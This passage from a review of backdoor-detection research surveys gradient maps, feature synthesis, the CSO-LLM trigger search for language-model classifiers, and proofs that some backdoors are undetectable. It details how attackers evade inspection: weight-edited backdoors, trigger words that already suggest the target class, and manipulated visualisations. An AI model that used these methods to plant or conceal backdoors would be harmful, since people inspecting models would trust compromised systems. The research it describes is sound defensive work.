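Sun and colleagues had already run such a test with 15 computer scientists who knew the basics of machine learning but not backdoors. They split the participants into three groups of five, showed everyone ten classifiers with the correct labels, and then asked each person to label 50 TrojAI classifiers as clean or backdoored.

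The group that used Denoised Smoothing was right 89% of the time. A second group saw ordinary adversarial examples, which are closer to Borji's optimised images, and was right 68% of the time. The third group saw saliency maps and was right 52% of the time, about what they would get by guessing if half the models were backdoored. This isn't surprising, since the saliency maps came from clean images without the trigger.

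The 89% reflects more than looking at the maps, because participants in the first two groups could also paste a suspicious region onto other images and see whether the predictions changed. On backdoored models, the patches they made had an average success rate of 97% with smoothing and 80% without, compared with at most 6% on clean models. The groups were also very small, and the classifiers came from the easiest TrojAI round and had only patch triggers.

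Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested far more people on a narrower task. They planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet network, four of each kind:

- a patch, such as a smiley face, at a random position;
- a style applied to the whole picture, such as jellybeans or wood grain;
- a natural object, so that the network labels photographs with a fork in them "cicada".

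They then used nine methods to make pictures of each trigger and asked 1,000 people to choose the real trigger from eight options. Nine groups of 100 people each saw pictures from a different method, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine.

No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time (guessing would be right 12.5% of the time), and none worked for the style triggers. Participants also didn't have to decide whether the network had a backdoor or which class was the target, so the study didn't measure false alarms. An inspector without a list of options would have a harder task.

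The way a method generated its images made a large difference. One approach, similar in idea to a bias map, searches for an image that maximises the target class's logit. It was among the best when a small network generated the image, but it failed when the researchers built the image from waves of different frequencies. A method derived from Neural Cleanse also failed. It had worked on very small triggers, but these patches covered about 8% of the image, and Zhao and colleagues found that clean networks have strong natural patterns of their own at that size.

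Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods, this time on images that already contained the trigger patch. Most of the methods were little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating it.

### What the best entries had in common

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a follow-up contest that used the same network. One team beat the previous best score of 49% by training an image generator to produce patches. Across the two studies, people found every patch and natural object with the help of at least one method, but the styles remained hard to identify.

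The contest also included four secret triggers, all natural objects, and entrants could use any method to identify them. Two entries had all four right, two had three, and one had only the spoon. The guesses came from specialists, so they show what a skilled inspector might achieve rather than what an ordinary viewer can see.

Both perfect entries compared the suspect network with a clean one. One ranked written concepts, such as "carrot", by how much more they affected the suspect than they affected an ordinary ImageNet model. The other trained the winning generator and looked for differences between the two models' predictions. Five entries are too few to establish that the comparison was the reason these two succeeded, but the result supports Borji's decision to use a reference model.

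Another entry, by Tagade and Rumbelow, identified three of the secret triggers but gives more reason for caution. They optimised pixels directly for the target class and found that maximising the logit tended to hide the trigger behind the class's stronger natural features, so they had to change the objective to make it visible. On MNIST, a small patch can appear beside a clear 9, but on ImageNet the class's ordinary features may leave little sign of it.

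### Searching for words instead of pixels

Text presents a different obstacle because it can't be changed by small amounts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A sign step can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a token can only be replaced with another token. An inspector could try every token in turn, but trying every phrase is impractical, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows over three quadrillion three-token phrases.

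Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, search this space one token at a time for language models that act as classifiers, for example by labelling a review "positive" or "negative". For each class t, they append a candidate phrase z to clean texts from the other classes and calculate

$$M_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_{-t}|}\sum_{s \ne t}\sum_{x \in D_s}\big(p(s \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)\big)$$

Here D_s is the set of clean texts of class s, and D_{−t} contains the texts of every class except t. A low value means the phrase moves predictions from the true class to t.

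This score alone ranks ordinary sentiment words too highly. In one model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the top tokens for "positive" included "Effective" and "adept", while "seriously" ranked 830th. Bias maps have the same problem, since the digit's own strokes appear alongside the trigger.

Li and colleagues solve it by adapting Class Subspace Orthogonalization, the penalty on a class's ordinary features that Yang and colleagues had used for images. They minimise

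$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\,C_t(z)$$

The penalty C is large when the phrase shifts the model's internal features in the direction from other classes' texts to real texts of class t. With the penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th to second.

The search scores each token on its own and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding each token to those candidates, keeps the best 20 longer phrases, and repeats until the score improves by less than 5%. Li and colleagues flag a two-class model if the best phrases for one class give an average margin above 0.9. With more classes, they test whether one class's margin is an outlier.

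The text experiments used two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and the meaningless token "mb", in four models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen3 families. The models classified film reviews by sentiment and questions by topic. In total, the search detected 448 of 480 backdoored models and correctly identified their target class, and it wrongly flagged 5 of 80 clean models. Without the penalty, it detected almost none of the backdoored models and flagged nearly every clean one.

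The recovered phrases were also accurate. For Qwen3-4B on the topic task, they contained 55 of the 60 tokens from the trigger "Tell me seriously" and included the trigger "mb" in all 20 cases. A person can read such a phrase directly, a clear advantage over a noisy image.

The search needs no clean reference model. The researchers choose its settings by making copies of the suspect model, planting a known backdoor in some of them, and seeing which settings find it. But the search is slow, taking about 23 hours even for a small model with two classes.

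Using gradients can reduce this to 20 minutes. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and Li and colleagues can optimise those numbers directly. This version caught 412 of the 480 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 clean ones. It doesn't recover the trigger, because the optimised numbers need not match any real token.

An attacker can defeat both versions by choosing words that already suggest the target class. The slower search caught all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" and the faster one caught eight, but neither caught any with "fabulous magnificent". That backdoor was less secret, though, because other positive words, such as "excellent", also triggered it, with a median success rate of 42% compared with 13% for "Tell me seriously". A filter that removes out-of-place words also stripped the trigger from the input.

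All these tests used models that choose from a fixed list of one-token answers. Li and colleagues leave models that write free text to future work. Someone inspecting such a model for backdoors would have no short list of target classes to check.

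## What does a map with no suspicious region prove?

Suppose the inspector compares every map of the suspect model with the reference model's and finds no region that looks like a trigger. Concluding that the model has no backdoor requires four premises:

1. Every backdoor changes the gradient with respect to the pixels, at the images where the inspector computes it.
2. The change has a visible shape.
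3. The gradient steps find that shape.
4. The inspector recognises it.

If one of these is false for some kind of backdoor, a model with that backdoor can pass the inspection.

### Where the premises hold

The premises have the most support when the attacker planted the patch through training data and always put it in the same place. In a linear classifier, a one-pixel trigger that works must brighten its pixel in the target class's map. In Borji's MNIST networks, gradient steps revealed the fixed patches for all four pairs of digits.

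Even here, the weakest premise is that a person would recognize a suspicious region. Borji knew where to look, and people in Sun and colleagues' study often misjudged classifiers when relying on ordinary adversarial examples. A patch that overlaps the target digit's strokes may not show up at all.

The first premise does not always hold, because a backdoor that responds only to a nearly complete patch leaves the gradient on a blank image unchanged. The second premise is false for backdoors triggered by warping the image.

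A map with no suspicious region is evidence that a model is clean, but the strength of that evidence depends on which backdoors attackers use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, and the inspection passes 95% of the clean ones. If all the backdoors are fixed patches and the maps reveal 90% of them, about 0.1% of the models that pass have a backdoor, down from 1% before the inspection. If attackers use triggers that the maps reveal only 10% of the time, about 0.95% of the models that pass have a backdoor, so passing is almost no evidence that a model is clean. These rates are invented, but an attacker who knows about the inspection has a reason to choose triggers that the maps rarely reveal.

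### Backdoors that don't come from training data

Most of the evidence about gradients and backdoors comes from models that learnt the trigger from altered images. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) instead edited the weights of trained models directly in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their triggers worked on at least 96% of images.

They then tested whether adversarial examples drift toward the target class, as they do in poisoned models. For each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they trained 20 clean models with different random seeds. They planted backdoors in ten by poisoning and in the other ten by editing the weights. They made untargeted adversarial examples from the whole test set, using ten gradient steps, and averaged the distribution of wrong labels over each group of ten models.

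The poisoned models' errors were skewed toward the target class, but the edited models' errors were not. Hong and colleagues give the class shares only as a chart, so the size of the difference is hard to compare with the 40% that Mu and colleagues measured. The result still undermines the first premise, because the edited models had working backdoors without the usual skew.

A second experiment is closer to what an inspector does with a map. Hong and colleagues used the method of Sun and colleagues to push test images with gradient steps, cropped the 4 × 4 patterns that appeared, and pasted them onto the whole test set. The table shows how often these patterns produced the target label in fully connected networks, which have no convolutional layers:

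| Dataset and original trigger | Poisoned model | Model with edited weights |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, square | 97% | 19% |
| SVHN, chequerboard | 84% | 18% |
| SVHN, random pattern | 70% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, square | 44% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, chequerboard | 65% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 91% | 13% |

In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the recovered patterns worked on only 14% to 18% of images, regardless of how the backdoor was inserted. Gradient steps can therefore also miss a backdoor inserted by data poisoning.

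Hong and colleagues suggest that poisoning creates a wide region of low loss around the trigger, which an optimiser finds easily, while editing creates a narrow one. This is plausible, but their measurements don't establish it. They measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, whereas an inspector changes the pixels. On triggered images, the curvature was also usually lower in the edited models, which normally means a wider region.

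Another of their results may be more relevant. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks with edited weights classified over 60% of the adversarial examples correctly, compared with 15% for the poisoned ones. Small gradient steps were much less effective on the edited models in general, not only at finding the trigger. Nobody appears to have made bias maps of such models, and Borji's larger steps might have a different effect.

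### Can a backdoor escape every efficient test?

Failing one test doesn't mean that a better one is impossible. Cryptographers have therefore asked whether a backdoor could escape all efficient tests, meaning all programs whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. For a test A that returns 1 when it flags a model, the advantage is

$$\text{Adv}(A) = \left|\Pr[A(\text{backdoored}) = 1] - \Pr[A(\text{clean}) = 1]\right|$$

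A test with an advantage of 0 does no better than guessing. Roughly, a backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test shrinks toward 0 as the problem gets larger. Making bias maps and flagging a model when a distance exceeds a limit is an efficient test, so a proof that a backdoor is undetectable can apply to it.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first formal definitions and proofs for undetectable backdoors. One proof covers any classifier if secure digital signatures exist. It assumes that inspectors can query the model but can't see its weights. Computing a bias map requires the weights, so this proof doesn't apply to bias maps. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that someone who can read the weights would easily discover this kind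 of backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a much stronger result, which holds even when the inspector has the weights and the training data. It covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The proof for the first kind assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The proof for the second assumes that no efficient program can detect a planted group of mutually connected points in a large random graph. If these assumptions are true, no efficient way of analysing bias maps can reliably expose these backdoors.

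Neither model resembles the networks people normally use for photographs. Two papers from May 2026 try to close this gap, and they differ in how much they prove.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, give a proof for pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They assume that Sparse PCA detection is hard. This is the problem of telling pure random noise from noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. They also assume that the original classifier is decisive enough that a little noise in its weights changes none of its predictions.

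The main dispute is about what counts as a clean model. The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, not with the original. Choudhary and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the noisy copy makes the same predictions as the original and has no planted trigger, so a sound detector should not flag it. Eggen and colleagues object that such weights don't arise naturally. Their objection matters in practice because an inspector with the original model could reject the supplier's version for its unexplained noise alone.

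On CIFAR-10, the backdoored networks' accuracy dropped by up to 8.5 percentage points. A noisy copy that makes the same predictions as the original would lose no accuracy, so an inspector who knows the original's accuracy could use the drop as a test for a backdoor. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only establishes that the inspector's advantage shrinks as the layers get wider, but it shows that the theorem may guarantee little for a network of ordinary size.

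Existing detectors nevertheless did badly. Choudhary and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which searches for triggers in both pixels and internal features. The mean advantage across nine combinations of network and dataset was 0.12.

Eggen and colleagues, who worked with ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, only conjecture that their backdoors are undetectable. They argue that detection amounts to deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from. They limit this argument to cases where the inspector has no clean model for comparison, so it doesn't cover an inspector who has a trusted ancestor of the suspect model, as in Borji's experiments. The argument still makes it harder to rely on a suspect model's maps alone, since Eggen and colleagues claim that an attacker can exploit directions that any trained network already uses to separate its classes.

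### Does data poisoning leave more to find?

These results concern attackers who control the training process or the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning the data would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods can pick out altered training images. Those methods need the training data, which the buyer of a finished model may not have.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit. Suppose the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. The training procedure has then learnt the rule from those examples. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the attacker's model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and responds wrongly to a share ε₀ of other inputs,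 the defender's copy h of the rule V satisfies

$$\Pr[h(x) \ne V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

If a backdoor works on 98% of triggered images and misfires on 1% of the rest, the copy is wrong at most 2% of the time. So if an attacker can use poisoning to plant a rule that works well, an efficient defender could learn that rule from examples.

This is less reassuring for an inspector than it sounds, because the defender needs examples that already contain the trigger, and an inspector who had those would have little need for a map. Kaneko also separates reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The theorem covers only reconstruction, so it doesn't guarantee that a poisoned backdoor will appear in a bias map.

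### Can an attacker change the picture?

A bias map may be misleading even if the gradients used to make it contain evidence of a backdoor. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) finds that someone who controls a network can manipulate its feature visualisations, which are images optimised to show what part of the network responds to. Bias maps are open to the same concern because they also come from optimised inputs.

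The method has a weakness because optimised images look very different from the images a classifier receives in use. After ten steps of 0.1, a blank image may contain strokes and specks that no real digit has. A network could respond differently to such images than to real digits with a trigger. An attacker who knew the procedure might exploit this to keep a region out of the map, or to add a harmless one as a distraction.

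Using several starting inputs and step sizes makes it harder to hide a backdoor, because the attacker has to mislead the inspector for all of them. It still doesn't guarantee that a network is clean. Borji found that his backdoored networks behaved like clean ones on clean images, and a network built to produce maps with no suspicious region would do the same.

### A region that nobody planted

A suspicious region doesn't prove there is a backdoor either, because clean networks can have small natural patterns that work much like triggers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that no method can separate these patterns from backdoor triggers without assumptions about the data or the attack.

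In one example, they pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels as "cat". The trained model then tended to classify other images containing a hat as cats. The altered photographs were fairly realistic and their labels were correct. In another example, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball".

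Inspecting a model, whether with a bias map or in any other way, can't show whether an attacker made its training pictures. An honest photographer could happen to collect exactly the same pictures of cats in hats that an attacker would have made. The two training sets would be identical, so the same training procedure would produce the same model from both.

According to Khaddaj and colleagues, every defence relies on an assumption, stated or not. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, and other methods assume that altered images form a separate group inside the network. Bias maps similarly assume that a planted trigger looks like a compact shape and is absent from the reference model, but a hat used as a trigger may meet neither condition.

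Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the average model output on images with a feature when k of the training images contain it. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

The advantage of this assumption is that it depends on what makes an attack succeed. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, it would also make a better trigger, so a defence has little reason to ignore it. But measuring strength this way requires the training data and many models. An illustration with a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images used 100,000 trained models, although the practical algorithm uses an approximation that needs less computation.

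### What to check next

If the map has a suspicious region, the inspector should paste it onto clean images and count, for each class, the predictions that change to the suspected target. A trigger that works only on eights would change about 10% of predictions over all ten digits, which could look like a weak effect.

The count also needs two controls. Pasting a random patch of the same size shows how many predictions change because something covers part of the image. Running the images with the suspicious region through the reference model, as Zhao and colleagues did with their patterns, shows whether a clean network responds the same way. If it does, the region is probably an ordinary feature of the class, unless both models inherited the same backdoor from a common ancestor.

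A difference between the models doesn't show intent, because their training data may have contained different natural shortcuts. If the supplier will share the training images, the inspector can look for images that contain the suspicious region and check their labels. A group of images of the digit 8 that all have the same patch and are labelled 9 is much better evidence of tampering than the map. Correctly labelled images of cats in hats wouldn't settle whether anyone tampered with the data, but the inspector would still know that a hat can fool the classifier.

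If pasting the recovered pattern onto 100 images changes none of the predictions, we can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than 3% of predictions on similar images. This shows that the pattern is not an effective trigger for such images, but the model may still have a backdoor. In Hong and colleagues' edited CIFAR-10 models, the recovered patterns worked on 13% of images, although the real triggers were highly effective.

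When the map shows nothing, the inspector can check the optimised images one by one for a patch that changes position between them, then try a method that searches internal features. Fine-tuning on clean data is less certain to work, since it lowered the success rate of Hong and colleagues' edited backdoors by at most about 11%. If the model has to be trustworthy, it may be better to ask the supplier for proof that the training followed an agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and Hong and colleagues note that producing such a proof efficiently is not yet practical.
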